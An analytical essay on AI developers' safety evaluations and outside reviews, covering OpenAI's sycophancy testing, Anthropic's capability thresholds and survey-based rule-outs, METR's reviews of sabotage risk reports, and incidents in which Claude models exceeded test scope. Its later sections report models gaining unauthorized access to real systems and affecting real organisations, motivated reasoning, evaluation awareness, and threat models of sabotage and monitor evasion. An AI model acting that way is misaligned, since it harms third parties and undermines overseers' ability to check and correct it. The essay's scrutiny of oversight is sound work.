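The new sycophancy test appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August. On a scale where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the test scores may somewhat overstate the improvement, but the trials suggest that much of it was real.

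OpenAI then widened its testing to related harms. In October 2025, it reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and created new evaluation sets. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) confirmed that tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion or mania were now part of OpenAI's standard pre-launch safety review. By the time of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company was simulating long conversations that changed in response to the model's answers, which was a substantial improvement because some problems emerge only after many exchanges.

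However, none of the cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 Instant or the August 2026 update to ChatGPT's default models gives a sycophancy score. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but outsiders can no longer follow the result from one default model to the next. OpenAI does keep its promise to disclose known limitations, since the cards report several results that got worse. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 Instant cards do not mention a volunteer phase or what expert testers thought of the models' personality.

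The most important promise was to let behavior problems block a launch, and OpenAI's record on it is mixed. The company released GPT-5.1 although both versions did slightly worse than their predecessors on the offline test of emotional reliance. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for the August 2026 update, reports a larger decline. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, so unacceptable replies roughly tripled. OpenAI launched the model anyway because it had seen no increase in bad replies during trials with real users.

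As in April 2025, reassuring results from a trial with users outweighed a worrying result from another test. But the 2026 trial checked for harmful replies, whereas the 2025 one mostly measured whether people liked the model. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better than the default model of May 2026, which had scored 85.2%. So there was a reasonable case for launching.

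The trials are still weak evidence about rare harms. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.1 card that its early measurements had wide error bars, because bad replies are uncommon and the trials are fairly small. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations with the old version contains a harmful reply, and a trial covers 100,000 conversations with each version. If the new version is 50% worse, it will have about 15 harmful conversations compared with the old version's 10, a difference that could easily be chance. In May and August 2026, OpenAI said it would investigate why its offline tests and user trials disagreed.

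Evaluations later led OpenAI to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. But the commercial pressure that favored HH continued. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but kept it available until February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

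## Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6: when tests could no longer rule a danger out

OpenAI approved the sycophantic update to GPT-4o partly because it had no launch test for sycophancy. Anthropic, by contrast, had plenty of tests for dangerous abilities, but between May 2025 and February 2026 its Claude models began to pass them, which made it harder to show that a new model was below the next capability threshold. When the company launched Claude Opus 4.6, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not replace a junior AI researcher. Later that month it rewrote the policy that had called for such conclusions.

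### Why a failed test can say more than a passed one

Nobody can directly test whether a model would help a government build a better biological weapon. So Anthropic, like OpenAI, tests models on easier tasks that any dangerous model could do, and rules the danger out if a model fails them.

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold covers models that could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic worries that such models could speed up AI progress until its methods of assessing and limiting risk no longer worked. To check whether models had reached the threshold, it gave them scaled-down versions of research projects its staff had done. A junior researcher who couldn't do most of these projects would not be good enough for the job, so a score below 0.6 rules out that a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 explains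 that a higher score only calls for closer scrutiny. The projects are short and well defined, while a real researcher also has to keep a project going for weeks and work with colleagues.

This method works only while most models fail. Suppose one in ten new models is over a threshold, and 98% of those pass an easy test. At first, only 10% of the models below the threshold also pass. A fail then lowers the chance that a model is over the threshold from 10% to 0.2%, and a pass raises it to 52%. A few years later, models have improved and 90% of those below the threshold pass. A pass now raises the chance only from 10% to 11%.

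A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. A company learns little from running such a test. It can look for harder tests, ask people for their judgment, or protect the model as if it were dangerous, and Anthropic tried all three.

A failed test can also understate a model's abilities if the testers did not draw out everything it can do. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with the company's standard supporting software and 427 times faster with an experimental version of that software. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about eight hours to make the code 200 times faster and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster.

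### Opus 4: extra protection without proof of danger

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. At Level 2, it trains models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guards against opportunistic theft. Level 3 is meant to stop sophisticated attackers without government backing. It adds programs that monitor conversations and block information about weapons, along with more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow the theft of a model because its file is enormous.

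The policy required the higher level if a model reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. So the people who wanted lighter protections had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove that the boosters were not ready.

This rule mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. In a trial on acquiring biological weapons, participants helped by Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for a control group. According to *Claude 4*, an online primer, this was 2.53 times the control group's score, just under Anthropic's limit of 2.8. The ratio for Sonnet 4 was 1.70. Several outside red-teamers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

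Anthropic released Opus 4 with Level 3 protections as a precaution, without concluding that the model was over the threshold, and kept Sonnet 4 at Level 2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models explains that the company could not "clearly rule out" the danger from Opus 4. The new safeguards blocked every harmful response when staff reran their biology prompts on Opus 4.

Anthropic launched two models on the same day with different protections, and the difference matched their test results. This is fairly good evidence that the results affected the decision, but they may not have been the main reason for the precaution. Anthropic had expected since its previous model that it might soon need Level 3, and it described the decision as proactive, letting it refine the protections before it needed them.

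Caution was also practical because the protections were ready and Anthropic expected the conversation filters to add only moderate computing costs. The company could therefore act on a doubt it never resolved. Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on its policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

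### Opus 4.5: the tests start to run out

In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 passed most of Anthropic's tests meant to rule out AI R&D-4, the next level of danger. Three months later, Opus 4.6 did so by larger margins.

| Test | Score at which a rule-out becomes doubtful | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 16.5× | 34× |
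| Speeding up low-level code (best result) | 100× | 252× | 427× |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language (complex cases) | 90% | 69% | 66% |

Anthropic still judged Opus 4.5 to be below the threshold, but wrote that this "required careful judgment". Part of the evidence was a survey of 18 technical staff, most of them recruited from the 30 heaviest users of the company's programming tool, Claude Code. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. None thought it could completely automate a junior researcher's job, although two called it a near-complete replacement, with significant caveats. The median participant estimated that it doubled their productivity.

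The company would count the threshold as ruled out if fewer than half of the 18 participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median productivity estimate was below 3x. This was a very weak rule, because eight participants could have answered yes and the survey would still have counted toward a rule-out. Most people would take it as a warning if eight experienced users believed that a model could do a junior colleague's whole job.

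The biological tests were also close. The CBRN-4 threshold covers a model that could raise a second-tier national weapons program to the level of a first-tier one. Anthropic asked experts with PhDs to write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. It had decided in advance to treat a score more than twice the control group's as an important signal, and the group using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the control group. Their instructions still contained errors that would have made them fail. Anthropic ruled out that the model had reached the threshold, but warned that a clear rule-out "may soon be difficult or impossible".

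For automated research, Anthropic found a sensible way around the problem. If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the policy required Level 3 security, which the company already had, and a written argument that the model was unlikely to do serious harm by pursuing its own goals. Anthropic promised to write such an argument, which it called a sabotage risk report, for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It would then meet the requirements whether or not a model had crossed the threshold.

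### Opus 4.6: the survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model had saturated most of the automated tests for AI research, and that the company would probably stop using them. The model had also saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, though the policy set no formal threshold for cybersecurity. The finding on AI R&D-4 was now based mainly on a new survey.

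Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6, with better tools and supporting software, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It told them to answer yes if they thought the chance was over 50%. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Several of those five had also given conflicting answers. Some, for example, doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The card's summary of the results therefore says that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become such a replacement.

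Anthropic made two important changes from the previous survey. It deliberately included people who were not heavy users, because those who get the most out of a model may have work that is unusually easy to automate. This was reasonable, but lighter users also know less about what the model can do. Anthropic also dropped the preset passing mark, and said only that it would expect a model over the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all parts of the company.

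Anthropic called this rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. It also disclosed that its staff, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 to debug its own test software and analyze the results. A model with bad intentions could in principle have exploited this, although Anthropic found no sign of them in Opus 4.6.

In its virus trial, where fewer critical errors mean a more dangerous model, Anthropic lowered the threshold it treated as an important signal from an average of 4.5 errors out of 18 to 1.8. There was a case for this, since even one critical error would probably make the instructions useless. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, which was above both thresholds. But the change meant later models could improve more without crossing the threshold, and Anthropic's description of the trial no longer included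 the twofold limit that Opus 4.5 had almost reached. Participants also had three days instead of the four allowed in the Opus 4.5 trial, which may partly explain why they did slightly worse with the newer model.

The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the final decision, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with Level 3 protections. The sabotage risk report came out shortly after the launch, and METR (2026), an outside evaluator, reviewed it separately.

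### METR's review of the survey

Anthropic used the survey again in its February 2026 risk report to support its claim that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR then examined this part of the report in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). For the review, Anthropic showed METR the survey's questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations.

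The most serious flaw was that the lowest answer a participant could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% would tick the same box as someone who thought it was zero. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the survey would still have shown 0 of 16, even though the company would have been facing a large risk.

METR also doubted that people can judge such questions well. Running randomized trials on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it skeptical of what people report about AI's effects on their own work. It was especially skeptical when people who had not used a model much guessed what that model could do with better tools.

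The survey's wording may have nudged people toward low answers. Participants first read that the survey was one of the company's main inputs on whether to rule the next safety level in or out. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered both the wording and the small sample minor problems.

It took a similar view of the follow-up. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, and Anthropic had contacted only those whose answers implied more risk. METR, which had seen only summaries, had no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard. Anthropic had a good reason to contact people whose answers were inconsistent. But some of the other eleven may have misunderstood the question too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the real one. Because Anthropic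 questioned only the five, it could find mistakes that overstated the risk but not ones that understated it.

One of the five never directly said that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR (2026) considered this a significant issue and thought it would be more accurate to say that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the risk report.

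METR's last objection was to the threshold itself. A model could be dangerous without fully replacing researchers. If it could write all the code, run the experiments and analyze the results while people only chose the direction, AI progress might still accelerate enormously.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied mainly on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, namely its own tests of the model and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but allowed METR to publish it without redactions.

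### How the conclusion could be right and the evidence weak

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar verdict in *Claude Opus 4.6*, written soon after the launch. He thought Anthropic was right to release the model with Level 3 protections, and he found it plausible from the test scores that Opus 4.6 was close to the threshold but not over it. But he thought the company's process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for the next major model. He objected in particular to the 50% mark, because to clear a model "you need to rule out ASL-4, not deem it unlikely". He also suspected that the follow-up might have amounted to reminding the five how important it was not to say yes.

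Someone can reach the right conclusion from a weak test because they already had good reasons to believe it. Opus 4.5 had seemed to be below the threshold only three months earlier, and no one in the later survey thought Opus 4.6 was a bigger step up than Opus 4.5 had been. Anthropic had also found many real research tasks that a junior researcher could do easily but Opus 4.6 could not. So an informed person might have put the chance that Opus 4.6 was over the threshold at 5% before seeing the survey.

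Suppose a model below the threshold has a 90% chance of producing a clean survey, in which nobody says yes after the follow-up. Suppose a model just over it has a 50% chance, because many people would be unsure and would tick "unlikely". A clean result then lowers the probability that the model is over the threshold from 5% to 2.8%. The model is very probably below the threshold, but that was already 95% likely before the survey.

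Suppose that a later, much stronger model has a 40% chance of being over the threshold. The same clean result would lower this only to 27%. In the earlier example, where a launch brings in 20 and a dangerous model loses 100, launching makes sense only if the risk is below 20%. A company that had learned to trust clean surveys would launch this model anyway. METR limited its conclusion to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not cover more capable models such as Claude Mythos Preview.

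The evidence that persuaded METR also arrived too late for the launch decision. It was months of harmless public use, which a company can observe only after releasing the model. If Opus 4.6 had been dangerous, the public would have found that out by using it.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Zvi quotes, went further. He thought that relying on the survey was "totally against the spirit" of Anthropic's original policy, and that the original commitments would probably have required the company to halt development temporarily. The first criticism is fair, since the policy called for Anthropic to show that a model was well below a threshold, and the survey could not show that. The second seems too strong for the version in force at the time. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to have its sabotage report ready, which might have meant a short delay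 but not a long pause.

### What the new policy changed

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. The original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It required Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did.

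For each type of danger, the new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what Anthropic plans to do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. For a model that could automate research, for example, they include security that would probably stop even the most capable governments from stealing it. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, and publish risk reports with outside review.

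Anthropic also stopped specifying fixed safeguards for future levels of ability, an approach it had found "overly rigid". It instead uses risk reports to assess the overall danger from its models, based on what the models can do, how someone might misuse them and how well the protections work. Each report must explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

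Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher from its policy as a threshold. The new threshold covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now, Anthropic interprets this as a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This includes the partial automation that worried METR, but it is much harder to reach than replacing one junior employee.

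Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a model of this kind, it will hold the model back until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors have strong protections, it will delay until its own match theirs. In the more likely case, where the race is close and some competitors are careless, the policy does not require a pause. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, shows four more revisions by July.

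### Did Anthropic move the rule because it had begun to bind?

Anthropic's official reason for the change is that one company cannot make AI safe by stopping. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, gave a second reason, which relates more directly to evaluations. He wrote that declaring a model over CBRN-4, or over a research threshold above AI R&D-4, could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the old policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone. He therefore felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls, but he expected risk reports to be easier to write honestly when no conclusion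 would automatically trigger a pause.

He also described a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't show that it is high either. Opus 4 had been in this zone since its launch. Karnofsky thought a company that stopped at that point would persuade hardly anyone that the danger was real, and people would mostly see it as crying wolf.

It is easy to be suspicious of the timing. In November 2025, Anthropic warned that it might soon be unable to rule out that its models had reached the next thresholds. In February 2026, it expected models to cross one of them soon, and within weeks it had replaced the thresholds. It had also loosened a rule in October 2024, when it decided that an early level of autonomous ability would no longer automatically trigger stronger protections. Instead, reaching that level would lead to more testing and faster preparation of those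 protections.

Karnofsky answered that he had been pushing for the change for about a year and wished it had come sooner. He wrote that the policy had always allowed revisions, and that waiting until the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal to competitors. His account makes it less likely that Anthropic changed the rule to get a particular model released. Opus 4.6 was also already out, and the company had found it below both thresholds.

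But Karnofsky's account supports the critics on the main point. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to meet the security requirements by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. So the company did change the rule because it was about to become very burdensome. The disagreement is over whether it should have kept a promise it had come to think was harmful.

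Karnofsky believed that without a policy very much like the old rule, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The rule worked well for Opus 4 because the protections it required were difficult but possible. When the required protections were not feasible, the rule mostly gave people a reason to find that a model did not need them. Removing the automatic pause reduces that temptation, but also leaves a bad test result with fewer definite consequences. Karnofsky acknowledged that the incentive to improve safeguards might weaken, though he hoped that more realistic goals would make up for this.

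The new policy has already had one clear benefit. While reviewing Anthropic's first risk report under version 3, METR discovered how the company had worded its survey. The system card did not mention that the lowest answer covered everything up to 50%, or that one person had never directly answered. However, version 3 requires such a review only when a report covers a model over the new research threshold and omits information readers would need.

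Barkett and colleagues ask whether a company loosens its rules because of new safety findings or because of competition, and here the answer is fairly clear. The new finding was that Anthropic's tests could no longer show its models to be well below the thresholds. Under the old policy, that was a reason for more protection, and for AI R&D-4 the company did provide some with the sabotage report. For the higher thresholds, it changed the requirement instead, without new evidence that the models were safer. Karnofsky did not claim to have such evidence. He argued that a company pausing alone would do little good, and that preparing for requirements it could not meet was taking effort away from protections it could build.

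## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's outside reviews

Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 is a risk report, in which the developer explains what test results mean for the world outside the test. Readers given only a score have to work that out themselves. In a risk report, the developer describes how a catastrophe could come about (a threat model), gives evidence on how likely each step is, and ends with a stated level of risk, such as "very low".

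Misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, is especially hard to reduce to a score. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 is about models that tamper with the systems or decisions of the organization using them, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. A model might, for example, skew the results of safety research. The chance of sabotage depends on the model's goals, what it can do unnoticed and how closely people check its work, and no single test covers all three.

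### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic practiced writing a risk report on Claude Opus 4, a model it had already released, so no launch depended on the result. On October 28, 2025, five months after the release, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which put the risk of sabotage by the model at "very low, but not completely negligible". They avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that Anthropic had met a risk level fixed in advance, whereas they were only describing the risk as they saw it.

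Anthropic's risk report claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next. The report then examined nine specific routes to catastrophe, including one in which a model poisons the training data of its successors.

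According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the nonprofit evaluator material that the public did not see, including the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team, and sample data from the company's alignment tests. METR also interviewed key employees. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report.

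Anthropic's redactions were small and mostly covered training methods, and METR thought them reasonable. The only redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions concerned how far the models differed from their predecessors. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told the public what kind of evidence it had shared on this point.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was to Anthropic's use of the reasoning Opus 4 writes out before it answers as evidence that the model was not hiding anything. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down. It also wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. METR classed this as a minor issue, but a report works as a check only if some finding could have changed its conclusion.

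The outside review improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of the problems, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the drafting and the two reviews led them to revise their threat models. The work also supported training changes meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

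### An apparently clean record for Opus 4.6

Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report shortly after the model's launch in February 2026 and again rated the risk "very low but not negligible". It based this partly on the model's similarity to Opus 4.5 and earlier models, which had been widely used without any sign that they were coherently pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic acknowledged that this argument fails if the new model is dramatically more capable than the earlier one.

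Staff also had Claude Opus 4.5 review details of the environments in which Claude models practice tasks during training, and rate each one from 0 to 100 on how strongly it might encourage a model to seek power. No rating was above 18, though the grading failed in a small minority of environments. Using a model as the reviewer allowed Anthropic to inspect far more material than people could read. It also meant trusting one Claude model to assess the training of the next, and Anthropic had to argue separately that its models had little opportunity to collude.

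For its review, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. Its main objection was that the alignment tests might not be sensitive enough, partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell it is being tested. METR knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It also wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

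That month Anthropic also published the first *Risk Report* (2026) to cover its models as a group. METR (2026) favored this broader format in a progress report that June, arguing that periodic reviews of a whole company are a much more promising way to assess misalignment risk than reviews of one model when it goes public. METR had tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. One reason to prefer it is that staff start using a new model before the public does, so a review at launch comes after internal use has begun, and a report published after launch comes even later.

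### "Very low" becomes "low"

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. It renames the sabotage category "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" and concentrates on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff were already using heavily. Anthropic's argument now has eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to pervade a model's behavior, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from misalignment that shows up only in some situations.

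Anthropic raised its rating for this category from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, though it thought the evidence might still support the old rating. Unplanned incidents thus led Anthropic to raise a rating that it had not raised in response to the alignment tests that made up much of the earlier reports.

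The August report also disclosed mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production run that directly trained a model on misaligned behavior. Disclosing them was valuable, but Anthropic presumably knew about them before it started writing the report.

### The transcripts that the first scan missed

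On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access to the open internet.

Anthropic had found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (logs of what a model did in each test) from tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on September 9, explains that this scan was incomplete. The company had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found the missed set, which contained a fourth incident, in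 August "while assembling transcripts to share with METR".

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. An initial pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It was already in the logs when Anthropic rated that model's risk "very low" and METR agreed. METR had counted weeks of public use without a major incident as evidence of safety. That statement was still true, since this incident happened in a test before the launch. But Anthropic took about seven months to notice it, which makes any absence of known incidents less reassuring. METR had correctly suspected that there was more misbehavior to find.

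Having to satisfy an outside reviewer seems to have helped Anthropic discover that transcripts were missing. A company searching for its own purposes can stop when it has enough to report, but to hand its records to someone else, it has to work out what a complete set would be. Anthropic might have found the gap anyway, because it was already studying the incidents closely. Its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), promised both its own analysis and a review by METR.

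METR's earlier reviews did not lead anyone to find the January incident, though it was already on file when METR examined the case for Opus 4.6 in February and March. Those reviews centered on Anthropic's written argument, while in August the company was gathering raw transcripts. One episode is weak evidence, but it suggests that asking a company for records is more likely to reveal something new than asking for an argument, which mostly leads the company to improve the argument.

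Outsiders can find problems most directly by running the model themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did this with Mythos 5, so it did not depend on Anthropic to search the right files. It published its findings on August 4. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations.

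Anthropic described the incidents differently to different audiences. In the August 31 post, it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems (motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task). But it had also written to Congress that the hacking was "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from this claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces nine complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including one about the letter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled it better.

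### The review of October 20

On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

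METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR described the risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

This was a much harsher view than METR had taken a year earlier, in 2025, when it found the evidence for Anthropic's pilot reasonably complete and rigorous enough to support the conclusion. Opus 4 often made clear errors on long tasks, so there was less need to know what its goals were. A developer has to show more about the goals of a more capable model, and about the monitoring that would catch it misbehaving, so the evidence had not necessarily become worse.

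Confidently ruling out misalignment is a demanding standard, and Anthropic does not claim to meet it by giving a rating of "low". But one of the report's eight claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely", and the reviewers' criticism applies directly to that claim.

The reasons for the agreement matter. Suppose that a catastrophe can happen only if a model is misaligned, is capable enough to cause one, and gets past the monitoring, so that the overall chance is the product of those three chances. A company and a reviewer could agree on today's risk for different reasons, and then disagree enormously about the risk from a stronger model.

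| | Misaligned | Capable enough | Gets past monitoring | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, today's model | 2% | 20% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Reviewer, today's model | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Company, stronger model | 2% | 50% | 25% | 0.25% |
| Reviewer, stronger model | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

The reviewer and the company gave the same estimate for the current model, but the reviewer's estimate for the stronger model is 20 times the company's. Their agreement about the current model is therefore a poor guide to the next one. METR's agreement in October has the same limitation. It covers the models Anthropic had in July 2026 and will become less informative as their successors become more capable.

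The reviewers also disclosed that the internal version contained examples Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and that these examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since a detailed account of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. Still, the public version gave readers too favorable a picture of the monitoring, and only someone who had seen both versions could have told them so.

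### More access and more redaction

By then METR was doing a far deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees inside the company for more than eleven weeks, starting on August 12, and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

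The public saw relatively little of what METR learned. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, and many critics of the AI race share it. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that they depended on evidence it couldn't show. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgment of that evidence instead of Anthropic's.

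The redactions also hid Anthropic's estimate of how close it was to a threshold. The company had set an early warning level at a doubling of the pace of progress, and said in August that it had not reached that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup of more than two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

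METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning level. As with the survey of 16 employees in February, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion but questioned how the company had reached it.

### Who can redact, delay or veto

In October 2026, Anthropic made outside review more permanent. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access much like an employee's. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with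 colleagues.

Anthropic gave up its veto over what this team publishes. It can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to the terms quoted by Dmytro Syzov (2026) of the Ukrainian site InternetUA. These terms are better than those for the October 20 review, which Anthropic could have suppressed entirely. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

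OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. How much the assessors can publish depends largely on how broadly OpenAI interprets "confidential", since most of what they see is not public. A delay could also matter a great deal if the findings bear on a launch days away.

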